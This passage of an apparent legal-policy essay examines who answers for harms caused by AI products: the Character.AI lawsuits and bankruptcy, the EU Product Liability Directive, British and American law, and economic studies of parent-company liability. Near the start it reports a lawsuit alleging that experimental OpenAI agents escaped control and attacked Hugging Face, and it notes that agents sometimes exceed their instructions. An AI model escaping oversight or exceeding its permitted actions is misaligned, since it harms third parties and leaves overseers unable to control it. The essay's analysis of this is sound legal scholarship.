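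The state's case could reveal more about parent companies. In the opening paragraphs, the state refers to the Foundation and OpenAI Group together as "OpenAI", so it is unclear what each is supposed to have done. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release, but these agents ran on unreleased OpenAI models. A claimant would want to know whether the committee had any say over internal tests and whether anyone told it about the earlier escapes. If its members were told and let the tests continue, the Foundation's role would start to resemble Williams's at the Muskegon plant.

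According to the state, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. That may show that nobody at OpenAI knowingly let the attack continue, but it also supports the state's argument that the delay exposed serious gaps in monitoring.

OpenAI might also say that nobody could have predicted what the agents would do. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) answer a similar defence by pointing out that a defendant need only foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. In their view, companies already know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the risk they must guard against. This argument is persuasive for a company that has seen dozens of escapes, but it would be harder to apply to the first escape.

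California is suing under its unfair competition statute and for public nuisance. It seeks an injunction, penalties and an order to remove the danger. A win would not establish that the Foundation owed Hugging Face a duty of care in negligence, though the evidence might help a later claimant.

### Suing a company outside the group

Most deployers buy their AI from a company that does not own them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its website chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages and, as Blycha and colleagues note, rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It had no need to consider the chatbot's supplier, and Moffatt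 had little reason to sue anyone else because Air Canada could easily pay.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Derek Mobley sued the supplier of software that employers used to screen job applicants. He had applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and he was rejected each time. He alleged that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. A federal judge in California allowed him to argue that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it part of the decision to reject applicants. She did not decide whether the software discriminated.

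The agency argument depends on American employment discrimination statutes, some of which expressly cover an employer's agents, so it does not carry over to injury claims. The reasoning is still of interest because the judge looked at the job the software did for the employers, and it made no difference that Workday owned none of them. A developer whose model only drafts letters for a recruiter would be much further from the hiring decision than one whose model rejects candidates.

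### The chatbot maker and Google

The best-known attempt to hold a richer company behind an AI product liable followed the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, in February 2024. He had had long and intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which ran the app. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, and Google (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

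Character.AI's founders had worked at Google before starting the company in 2021. In August 2024, according to Fortune (2026), Google took a licence to use Character.AI's technology, and the founders and dozens of colleagues went back to work for Google. Dupré puts the value of the deal at $2.7 billion. Google made the deal about six months after Sewell's death, so the deal could not have caused it. Nor would the deal support a claim that Google had failed to supervise a business using its licence, because Google was the licensee and Character.AI the licensor.

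Garcia relied mainly on Google's earlier links to the product. She alleged that Shazeer and de Freitas had developed the underlying technology at Google, that Google had helped build it into the app, and that Google had supplied computing services while knowing the product was dangerous.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in central Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. She let Garcia pursue two theories against Google. One was that Google made a component of the product, the language model, and substantially participated in integrating it into the app. The other was that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies by substantially helping it while actually knowing of the wrongdoing. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

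Google said that it and Character.AI were entirely separate, and that it had not created, designed or managed any part of the app. The judge did not decide who was right, because on a motion to dismiss an American judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, much as an English judge does in a jurisdiction ruling.

The component theory is the closer of the two to *Vedanta* because it depends on how far a company involved itself in another company's product. A developer that sells plain API access can reasonably argue that it only supplied a part, but that argument is much harder for one that sends engineers to design the client's system. Aiding and abetting is less promising for most claimants because it requires actual knowledge, which a developer that carelessly failed to investigate would not usually have.

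Google and Character Technologies then agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits, Fortune reported in January 2026, and the court filings contained no admission of liability. The settlements covered Garcia's case and four related ones, on confidential terms, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) describes three more complaints that other families had filed in the meantime. One accused the app's creators of having "walked away a billion dollars richer". By July 2026 the companies had also signed agreements with the families in Colorado, according to MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026), and were awaiting the judges' approval required because the claimants were children.

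As in Vedanta and Dyson, the cases settled before a court decided liability, so no court has found Google responsible for what happened on Character.AI. Judge Conway's ruling does not bind other judges, but it shows that a claim against a company with no controlling stake in the deployer can survive a motion to dismiss.

### When the deployer runs out of money

On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business. Investors had valued it at more than $1 billion in 2023. The company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to court filings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

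The company had financial problems besides the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny cites figures from the chief executive's sworn declaration, as reported by the news site 404 Media. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing between $8 million and $9 million a month, which it described as an improvement. A business like this could become unable to pay damages before it had lost a single trial.

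Character.ai planned to sell its business under the court's supervision and to keep operating in the meantime. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property. The $20 million would cover less than three months of losses at the August rate.

People with unpaid injury claims usually rank behind a bankrupt company's secured lenders and share what remains with its other ordinary creditors. A buyer in this kind of sale can often take the business free of its old debts. Insurance may help, but Bot Mutiny found no explanation in the early filings it reviewed of how the company would treat the lawsuits. Families who had already received their settlements from the company should be much better off than anyone still waiting.

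Character.AI was both developer and deployer for most of its history, but to save money it stopped developing its own foundation models and began adapting models whose weights other developers had published. If one of the adapted chatbots harmed a child, her family would be left with a bankrupt deployer and a model developer that had almost no control over the copy Character.AI was running. Google would also be a less obvious defendant, unless it had helped with the newer product.

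In Florida, even a family that won its claim against a solvent partner might not have recovered the full award. Unlike English law, Florida law generally makes each negligent defendant pay only its own percentage of the award. If a jury had awarded a family $10 million and found the chatbot's maker 80 per cent responsible and its partner 20 per cent, the partner would have owed $2 million. The family would have had to seek the other $8 million from the bankrupt maker.

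## Do product liability and AI statutes already make the developer answer?

The family in that example would be much better off under the European Union's new product liability rules. If both companies were liable under them, the family could recover all $10 million from the solvent one without proving that either had been careless.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive and expressly counts software as a product. The injured person has to prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Liability is strict, meaning the manufacturer pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. She can still sue in negligence, so the directive does not abolish claims like David Chandler's, but it may make some of them unnecessary.

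### Where and when the new rules apply

The directive covers products that companies first supply or put to commercial use in the EU on or after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring them under the new ones. Developers update their models often, so many models already on sale could soon fall within the directive.

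A directive binds governments, so an injured person generally cannot rely on it against a private company until the member state has written it into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found late in the summer that only three of the 27 member states (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had done this. Twelve had draft laws, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October, and that the official gazette published it on 27 October, while Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. At least four countries have therefore finished, and others on Reed Smith's list may have done so since.

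CMS's *Transposition Time* adds that Northern Ireland, although outside the EU, must implement the directive by the same deadline. A patient in Belfast could then have rights that a patient in Liverpool lacks.

### Who counts as the manufacturer?

Suppose the patient whom the triage chatbot told to stay at home lives in Germany, where both the chatbot and the model behind it went on sale in January 2027. The deployer is a manufacturer because it developed the chatbot and sells it under its own name. The developer is a manufacturer too. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) cites the directive's preamble, under which developers of software, including AI systems, should count as manufacturers.

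The model is also a component of the chatbot. A component can be intangible, and the term includes a "related service", meaning a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. API access fits this definition well. The teddy bear Kumma, for example, could not hold a conversation without OpenAI's model, even though the model was not inside the toy. A developer would therefore struggle to argue that it had supplied only a service and no part of the product.

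The maker of a defective component is liable if the component made the whole product defective and the product's manufacturer built it in or agreed to someone else doing so. The developer need not own shares in the deployer, approve its product or know that the product exists. If the model itself is defective, the patient does not have to prove what a *Chandler* claimant must prove about one company's involvement in another's business.

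A cloud company that only resells the model is probably a distributor. It is liable only if the patient cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, asks the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier, and gets no answer within a month. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and any authorised representative are liable alongside it, so she may not have to sue in California.

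A company can also be a manufacturer because it "has a product designed or manufactured", or because it puts its name on the product. The EU's Court of Justice applied the naming rule in *Fennia v Philips* (2022), after a coffee machine caused a fire in Finland. A Philips subsidiary had made the machine, which carried the Philips trade mark. The court held that a company which lets its mark appear on a product counts as the producer, even if nothing else suggests that it made it. The ruling interpreted the 1985 directive, but the new directive's wording is very similar. A parent that lends its brand to a subsidiary's chatbot should expect the same result. The result is less clear if a small label names the model inside the chatbot, because a company can say it supplied a part without presenting itself as the maker of the whole.

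### What "manufacturer's control" means

English judges in *Vedanta* and *Okpabi* examined a parent's control over its subsidiary's business. The EU directive uses "manufacturer's control" for something narrower, a manufacturer's power over its own product after supplying it. A manufacturer has this control if it:

- adds a component, supplies an update or modifies the product, or authorises or consents to somebody else doing so; or
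- is able to supply software updates, itself or through another company.

Under the second part of the definition, a manufacturer can have control without ever using it, which prolongs its responsibility. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after it supplied the product, but it loses that defence if the product was still within its control and the defect came from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety.

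A developer that runs its model for API customers keeps this control for as long as it offers the model. If an update in March makes the model worse at recognising spinal emergencies, the developer cannot defend itself by showing that the January version was good. If it discovers a dangerous fault and leaves it in place, it also cannot defend itself by arguing that the model was as safe as anyone could make it when first released.

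But control does not make a company liable unless it is otherwise one of the businesses the directive covers. A holding company might be able to stop its subsidiary's releases without making, commissioning, importing or putting its name on any of them. It would not be liable under the directive, even though it has considerable control in the ordinary sense.

Downloadable models are harder to classify because the definition refers only to the ability to "supply" an update, not to install it. Many licences also allow users to fine-tune the model, which looks like consent to modification. On a literal reading, the developer would keep control of thousands of copies it cannot find. A court might well reject that result, perhaps by citing the directive's preamble, under which making a connection technically possible does not amount to consenting to it. A deployer that substantially modifies a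 model outside the developer's control becomes a manufacturer of the modified version.

Free and open-source software is exempt only if its supplier acts outside any commercial activity, and a company can act commercially without charging. Januschewsky, who builds software, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify. A large developer that gives away a model to attract paying customers would probably struggle to qualify too.

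### Was the model defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges have to consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable uses, the needs of the intended users, other products likely to be used with it and any ability to keep learning after its release.

The chatbot very probably fails this test, because people who consult a triage service are entitled to expect it to recognise a well-known emergency. But the model would probably have sent the patient to hospital if the deployer had not instructed it to do so only when certain. A component maker has a defence if the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design. The deployer's instruction was part of the chatbot's design, so the developer would probably escape liability.

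The patient could reply that a model sold for medical use should not follow an instruction to disregard likely emergencies, so the model was itself defective. This argument is stronger if the developer advertised the model to clinics than if it sold a general-purpose model with a warning against unsupervised triage. If the argument succeeded, the deployer's contribution to the injury would not reduce what the developer owed her, and the developer could not rely on any contract to limit its liability to her.

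The developer might also argue that bad advice is not a defective product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice held that wrong advice in an Austrian newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the tip had a toxic skin reaction. A chatbot's answer is advice too, but the software generates it, whereas a newspaper only carries what a columnist has written. This distinction seems persuasive now that software is expressly a product, though no court appears to have applied it to a language model.

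### What the patient has to prove

Once the patient has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Judges can protect trade secrets and require a company to present its evidence in an understandable form. In *Okpabi*, by contrast, the claimants obtained Shell's Control Framework from a former employee. According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government has acknowledged that the new duty goes beyond the country's existing rules on producing documents.

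A court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary use. A malfunction is less obvious when an AI system gives a calm, well-written but wrong answer than when a phone charger explodes.

If the patient proves a defect and her injury is of a kind that typically results from it, the court presumes causation. If technical complexity makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she has to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. Her experts' experiment with the deployer's instruction could be enough. The defendants may rebut any of these presumptions.

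The rules may still vary between countries. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording less demanding than "excessive difficulties", although the directive generally forbids member states to give claimants more protection than it does. Judges may have to decide whether the directive allows that wording.

### Which losses are covered?

The patient can recover for her injury and the earnings she loses because of it. Whether she can also recover for pain and suffering depends on national law. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless its owner used it only for work, and the loss of data that the owner did not use for work.

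It does not help the electrician, whose loss was purely financial. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent only loses a customer's savings. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

### The older British statute

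Great Britain still has the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the 1985 directive into British law. It too imposes strict liability but probably does not cover the triage chatbot. Clyde & Co report the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that English law has not generally treated software as a product unless it forms part of a physical object. A smart fridge is therefore a product, but an app on its own probably is not. A talking bear is clearly a product too, but if its answers come from a model on a distant server, a court would have to decide whether the model is part of that product.

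Under the Act's own-brand rule, a company is liable as a producer if, by putting its name or trade mark on a product, it has held itself out as having made it. A fashion house that licenses its name for a hairdryer could therefore be strictly liable for a fire, although it might owe no duty in negligence because it never checked the wiring. The rule helps claimants considerably, but not if the harmful product is software that the Act does not cover.

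The Law Commission, the public body that reviews the law of England and Wales, has described the Act as "no longer fit for purpose", according to Wiggin's *Product Liability*. It published its consultation paper, *Product liability*, on 8 October 2026 and will accept responses until 14 January 2027. It proposes to keep the existing defences but update them for digital products. It would also restart the long-stop, the period after which nobody can sue however recently the harm appeared, whenever a producer substantially modifies its product. A developer that kept rebuilding its model might then remain exposed to claims for as long as it sold the model. Parliament would have to change the Act for these proposals to take effect.

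There is some political pressure to make developers liable. The parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) concluded that AI developers are far too free to pass liability on to deployers, which are often less able to prevent harm. The government has also promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*), but it has not said whether it is considering a new right to sue.

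### European rules that do not compensate anyone

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The directive would have helped people who sued over AI under national fault-based rules. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. This would have helped claimants suing a negligent parent company that was not a manufacturer.

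The AI Act does not give the patient a claim for damages. It is mainly meant to prevent harm, and regulators enforce it. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act was already a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

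Article 25 of the AI Act divides regulatory duties among companies in the supply chain. A deployer takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then co-operate with the deployer and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must generally agree in writing with the provider on what information and technical access it will give.

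These duties could help the patient indirectly. If a medical chatbot failed to meet one of the Act's safety requirements, she could ask a court to presume that it was defective. A written agreement under Article 25 might also help a negligence claim by showing what the developer knew about the chatbot. But she may have to wait, because the EU has postponed many of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027, according to Clyde & Co.

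### American statutes and bills

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and the new state AI laws are narrow. Colorado replaced its AI Act in 2026 with a law under which courts divide fault between developers and deployers according to their relative responsibility. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain that this rule applies to claims under the state's antidiscrimination law over important decisions that automated systems materially influenced. It could apply to a job applicant like Derek Mobley, but not to a patient who complains only that a chatbot gave her dangerous advice.

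California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants keep their other defences, so a developer can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the deployer was at fault. The statute therefore does not determine when one company is liable for another's use of its model.

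The statute may also have less effect on juries than on lawyers. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in invented accidents involving AI, and 36 per cent put some of the blame on the AI system. The researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person and could not be at fault. Some of the blame moved to the victim or the user in between 27 and 73 per cent of the cases where people had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. In many states a victim's share of the fault reduces her damages. The participants each read brief descriptions and did not deliberate as a real jury would, and the experiment did not separate the developer from the deployer.

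The federal AI LEAD Act is still only a bill. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025 to let people bring product liability claims against AI developers in federal court. It will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress begins in January 2027. Congress could also pass a law that displaced state rules, and the wording of that law would determine whether ordinary negligence claims survived.

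### What negligence still has to cover

In Great Britain, negligence remains the main claim for someone injured by stand-alone software, whether the fault lay in the model or in how a deployer used it. In the EU, someone injured by a faulty model will usually prefer to claim under the directive. Claimants there will need negligence mostly where the model was sound, or where the company worth suing is not a manufacturer.

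Both problems arise if the chatbot's parent is a holding company that carelessly supervised the chatbot's safety. The parent did not make the chatbot or the model, and its name is on neither. A German court would have to apply Germany's ordinary law of fault, and an English court would have to apply *Chandler* and *Vedanta*. The developer that ignored the doctor's email is in a similar position if its model was not defective.

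The directive also protects only human beings, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not use it to recover losses from the alleged attack by OpenAI agents. A person harmed by an escaped experimental model might also have difficulty claiming, since a manufacturer has a defence if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Stanciuc reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new liability law to cover testing and development.

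Time limits would exclude other claims. Under the directive, a person has three years to sue after she learns, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Her right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. David Chandler learned that he had asbestosis 45 years after he left the brickyard, and a claimant with a similar delay would normally be too late even under the 25-year limit.

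## Should developers answer for harms caused by the businesses they control?

Many people injured by an AI product will have only a negligence claim, which is worth little if the company that injured them cannot pay. *Chandler* and *Vedanta* help them if a richer company involved itself in the dangerous activity. The law could go further and make developers liable for harm caused by deployers they had the power to control, whether or not they used that power. Economists and lawyers have debated such rules for decades, mostly with chemicals and oil in mind.

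### Unpaid victims and thin companies

Suppose a developer's subsidiary sells software that sets the dose on hospital infusion pumps. A software error injures several patients, who together need £40 million for care and lost earnings, but the subsidiary has only £5 million. If nobody else has to pay, the patients receive an eighth of what they need, and their families and the taxpayer bear the rest.

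This is a strong reason for somebody to pay, but not necessarily the developer. The state could compensate the patients, or Parliament could make the subsidiary buy insurance. A better reason for choosing the developer is that it can often reduce the risk more cheaply than anyone else. Suppose its model sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms, and 400 deployers use it for medical work. The developer might correct the fault once for £1 million. Otherwise each deployer might have to spend £50,000 on its own checks, a total of £20 million, and some would not do them.

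The law also affects how groups arrange their companies. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company that cannot pay for the harm it does has too little reason to prevent it. Building on this result, Hansmann and Kraakman argue in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) that limited liability also draws too much money into dangerous industries, because the owners keep the profits while outsiders bear part of the losses. Borrowing makes this worse, since secured lenders are paid before accident victims. LoPucki's *Death of Liability* (1996) compares the system to a poker game in which a player can win without putting chips in the pot.

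Some corporate groups have said openly that they separate their businesses to limit liability. Hansmann and Kraakman give the example of the tobacco company Philip Morris, which created a holding company to insulate each of its businesses from the others' liabilities. But groups also form subsidiaries to bring in outside investors or satisfy a local regulator, so a court cannot assume that a subsidiary with few assets was set up to avoid paying victims.

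Hansmann and Kraakman propose that shareholders pay, in proportion to their holdings, any damages for injury that the company cannot. This goes much further than *Chandler*, because even shareholders who had done nothing wrong would have to pay. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that the merits of the change depend on facts that are hard to establish, but they think those who defend limited liability should now have to justify it.

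### What limited liability protects

In the classic defence, *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (1985), Easterbrook and Fischel argue that limited liability saves shareholders the expense of watching managers closely. Other economists add that it lets investors spread their money over many companies. A nurse with £500 of shares in each of 20 companies does not have to investigate them all. If she could lose her house because of one company's accident, she would probably not buy shares at all.

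This argument is much weaker for a parent company. Easterbrook and Fischel themselves recognised that many of the benefits of limited liability do not extend to parents and subsidiaries, as Akey and Appel (2021) point out in *The Limits of Limited Liability*. A parent usually watches its subsidiary anyway. If the developer has to pay for harm caused by the infusion pumps, the nurse who owns shares in the developer may lose the £500 she invested, but not her house.

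Hansmann and Kraakman add that a large parent can usually bear the risk, because its businesses are unlikely to have accidents at the same time. This argument is weaker for an AI group whose medical, legal and engineering subsidiaries all use the same model, because one fault could harm the customers of all three at once.

A wider duty might also stop a developer from starting a risky but valuable subsidiary, such as one that looks for early signs of cancer in routine scans. Hansmann and Kraakman would reply that a business which can survive only by leaving its victims unpaid is taking a subsidy from them, and that society loses by keeping it going. That reply is persuasive if the subsidiary can charge for most of the good it does, but less so if most of the benefit goes to patients and hospitals that pay very little for it.

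Another defence is that lenders will protect the public. FindLaw, a legal information site, notes that accident victims may benefit when a company's creditors press it to reduce its risks. A bank might refuse to lend to the pump company until the company had tested its software. But a bank with security over the company's assets has less reason than the patients to worry about a £40 million claim.

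### What deployers know, and what developers might do

A hospital knows that its pumps are old, that one nurse covers two wards at night and that many of the patients are children, but the developer may know none of this. If the developer had to pay for every accident, the hospital or the pump company might leave all the precautions to the developer. Brooks (2002) notes in *Liability and Organizational Choice* that a small contractor may take less care if it expects victims to pursue its rich client.

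The usual answer is that the deployer remains liable too, and that a developer which pays damages can claim a contribution from it. This gives a solvent hospital good reason to be careful, but has little effect on a deployer with no assets to lose. The developer would then have to rely on its contract, for example by requiring a pharmacist to check each dose and cutting off access if nobody does.

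Developers might instead refuse to supply risky businesses. Suppose a hospital pays £200,000 a year for access to a model that saves it £3 million, and the developer expects to pay, on average, £300,000 a year in damages for accidents. At that price the developer is better off refusing, even though the model is worth far more to the hospital than the accidents cost. The developer could solve this by charging more, which the hospital would gladly pay. It is more likely to refuse if it cannot tell careful hospitals from careless ones and decides that healthcare is not worth the effort.

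Oil companies faced a similar choice after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude off Alaska in 1989. Congress and many states greatly increased liability for spills. Brooks reports that in response, the French company Elf Aquitaine stopped selling oil on terms that made it responsible for delivery. Companies that kept using independent tankers set up expensive systems to inspect them. An AI developer could inspect a few dozen hospital suppliers this way, but it could hardly inspect a million API customers.

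### The £40 million accident in numbers

The most important objection to *Chandler* for AI is that a parent can benefit from staying out of its subsidiary's affairs, because its duty depends on its involvement. The infusion pumps show how much a parent can gain this way.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the software will cause the £40 million accident. The expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) is £4 million. Spending £1 million on tests with nurses and pharmacists would cut the chance to 4 per cent and the expected harm to £1.6 million. The total expected cost would then be £2.6 million, £1.4 million less than without the tests. A reasonable company would therefore run the tests, and a court should find a company negligent if it skipped them.

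The subsidiary, however, has only £5 million to lose, so skipping the tests costs it an average of £0.5 million. That is less than the £1 million the tests cost, so it skips them.

A parent that owes the patients a duty whether or not it gets involved would pay the £1 million for the tests. It would then have taken reasonable care and would owe no damages, whereas without the tests it would expect to pay £4 million.

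Now suppose the parent owes a duty only if it involves itself in the subsidiary's safety. If it gets involved, it can pay £1 million for the tests, or skip them and expect to pay £4 million. If it stays out and leaves the subsidiary to skip the tests, it can expect to lose £0.5 million of its investment. Staying out is therefore the cheapest choice for the group, but it is by far the worst for the patients.

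| Rule and choice | Expected cost to the group | Expected harm left unpaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty only if involved; parent stays out, no tests | £0.5m | £3.5m | £4.0m |
| Parent owes a duty and pays for tests | £1.0m | £1.6m | £2.6m |
| Parent owes a duty and skips tests | £4.0m | £0 | £4.0m |
| Strict liability; parent pays for tests | £2.6m | £0 | £2.6m |

Even a well-designed duty of care leaves some victims without compensation. In the second row, the tests sometimes fail to prevent the accident, and the patients then get nothing because nobody was negligent.

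The example makes several assumptions. The companies care only about average costs, and the parent can afford the full £40 million. There is no insurance, legal bill or loss of reputation. The tests work equally well whichever company pays for them, and their cost does not come out of the subsidiary's £5 million. Courts never make mistakes about whether a company was negligent.

The example also assumes that the patients can prove causation. The tests would have prevented six accidents in ten, so they would more likely than not have prevented any given accident. If they had cut the risk only to 6 per cent, they would still have been worth £1 million but would have prevented only four accidents in ten. A patient with no better evidence than those figures would probably lose, and the parent would have less reason to pay for the tests.

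The reward for staying out shrinks if some of the other assumptions change. A subsidiary with more than £10 million to lose would run the tests without pressure from its parent, and a group would run them if it expected an accident to cost it more than about £8.3 million in lost business. Legal uncertainty can also reduce the reward. If a parent that stayed out still faced a one-in-seven chance of having to pay the missing £35 million, staying out would cost it as much, on average, as the tests. The references in *Chandler* to what a parent "ought to have known" may create some such risk.

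Developers also have commercial reasons to get involved, because clients pay for their engineers. But a group could keep that income by still sending engineers while telling them not to review safety, which is the part of its involvement most useful to patients.

### What polluters did when the law protected parents

Akey and Appel tested whether parent companies respond to liability. Their natural experiment was *Bestfoods*, the 1998 ruling on when a parent must pay to clean up its subsidiary's polluted site.

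Before *Bestfoods*, US federal appeals courts applied different tests depending on the region. Some held a parent liable if it had the power to control the polluter, and others if it actually exercised control. The rest generally required a reason to pierce the corporate veil. *Bestfoods* rejected the first two tests, so it gave parents more protection in the regions that had used them and changed much less elsewhere. About half the plants were in the regions where protection increased.

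Akey and Appel compared how emissions changed in the two kinds of region between 1994 and 2003. Their data covered 6,953 parents, with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants with the same parent, and also plants using the same chemicals, so differences between companies or substances could not easily explain the result. They focused on toxic waste released into the ground, the main target of the clean-up law.

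In the five years after the ruling, ground emissions rose by about 5 to 9 per cent at subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection, relative to other subsidiaries. The rise was about 17 per cent for subsidiaries of publicly traded parents. Plants without a parent showed no such rise, so a regional economic change is unlikely to have been the cause.

The plants polluted more because they made fewer improvements to their production processes, such as better equipment, that would have reduced waste. The rate of these improvements fell by at least 15 per cent. Output and employment barely changed, so increased production does not explain the extra pollution. It came mainly from subsidiaries with worse records of paying their bills. Shavell's theory predicts this pattern, because a parent's protection from liability matters most when its subsidiary cannot pay.

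Emissions rose by similar amounts in regions where courts had used the power test and regions where they had looked at actual control. The pump example implies a smaller rise under the actual-control test, because a parent could already have protected itself by staying out of its subsidiary's business. Perhaps staying out is harder for real parents than it is in the example. But the comparison covers only seven appeals courts, so it is weak evidence on this point.

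*Study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* (2024) later reported a much larger figure, with each extra layer of companies in a group associated with 39 per cent more toxic emissions. This is only a correlation. Groups may put their dirtiest plants in their lowest subsidiaries to avoid liability, but groups with many dirty plants may also have more layers for other reasons. Akey and Appel's smaller estimate is better evidence of the effect of liability.

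### Giving the dangerous work to somebody else

A parent that fears liability can also sell the subsidiary or hire an independent company. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for signs of this in the number of small firms entering American industries between 1967 and 1980. They focused on dangers such as toxic chemicals, which may cause disease decades after exposure, when a small company has already closed.

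Small firms multiplied faster in the more hazardous industries. Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that large companies were handing dangerous work to small firms to avoid paying damages, and estimated that this had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20 per cent. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, reached a similar conclusion about work that exposed employees to hazardous materials.

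But Hansmann and Kraakman point out that Ringleb and Wiggins did not report how many of the small firms were subsidiaries. This matters because a duty on parents would cover a subsidiary but might not cover an independent contractor. The motive is also uncertain, because small firms may enter an industry for reasons unrelated to liability, such as cheaper equipment.

Brooks found the opposite response in oil shipping. After the Exxon Valdez spill, shipowners and journalists predicted that the major oil companies would leave shipping to small operators with old ships and few assets. Brooks examined American shipping records from 1982 to 1996 for roughly the 20 largest companies. These companies ended up carrying more of their crude in their own ships than before, both in quantity and as a share of the total.

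Brooks argues that a contractor with little to lose is careless, and that an oil company might still have to pay for the contractor's spill or suffer damage to its own reputation. Chevron told Brooks that the best way to reduce the risk was to manage its own shipping. The more likely a company is to pay for its contractor's accidents, the less it gains by hiring a contractor with little to lose.

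These studies suggest that companies hand over dangerous activities when they expect the liability to go too, but not when they expect it to come back to them. A duty that applied only to parents would therefore give an AI group a reason to sell its pump company to the managers and license the model to them, since it could earn much the same profit through licence fees. Wilson (2020), in *When Is a Subsidiary's Negligence the Parent Company's Problem?*, offers a way to prevent this. Wilson argues that the duty comes from the practical relationship between the companies rather than from share ownership, so it could apply equally to joint ventures and supply chains.

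### How far do these findings apply to AI?

The pollution studies are most relevant to subsidiaries that do expensive safety work before a product goes on sale. Akey and Appel think output barely changed because much of the cost of preventing ground pollution, such as the price of new equipment, does not depend on how much a plant produces. Testing a model also costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a million. Better liability protection for parent companies might therefore reduce testing without leading to many more useful products.

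Giving parents more protection would not necessarily raise AI accidents by 5 to 9 per cent. A factory produces waste every day, whereas an AI product may work well for years and then injure someone. Reputation probably matters more in AI, because a developer's name often follows its model into other companies' products. Evasion may also be easier, since a group can move software to another company much faster than it can move a chemical plant. Some of these differences could make the effect larger and others could make it smaller.

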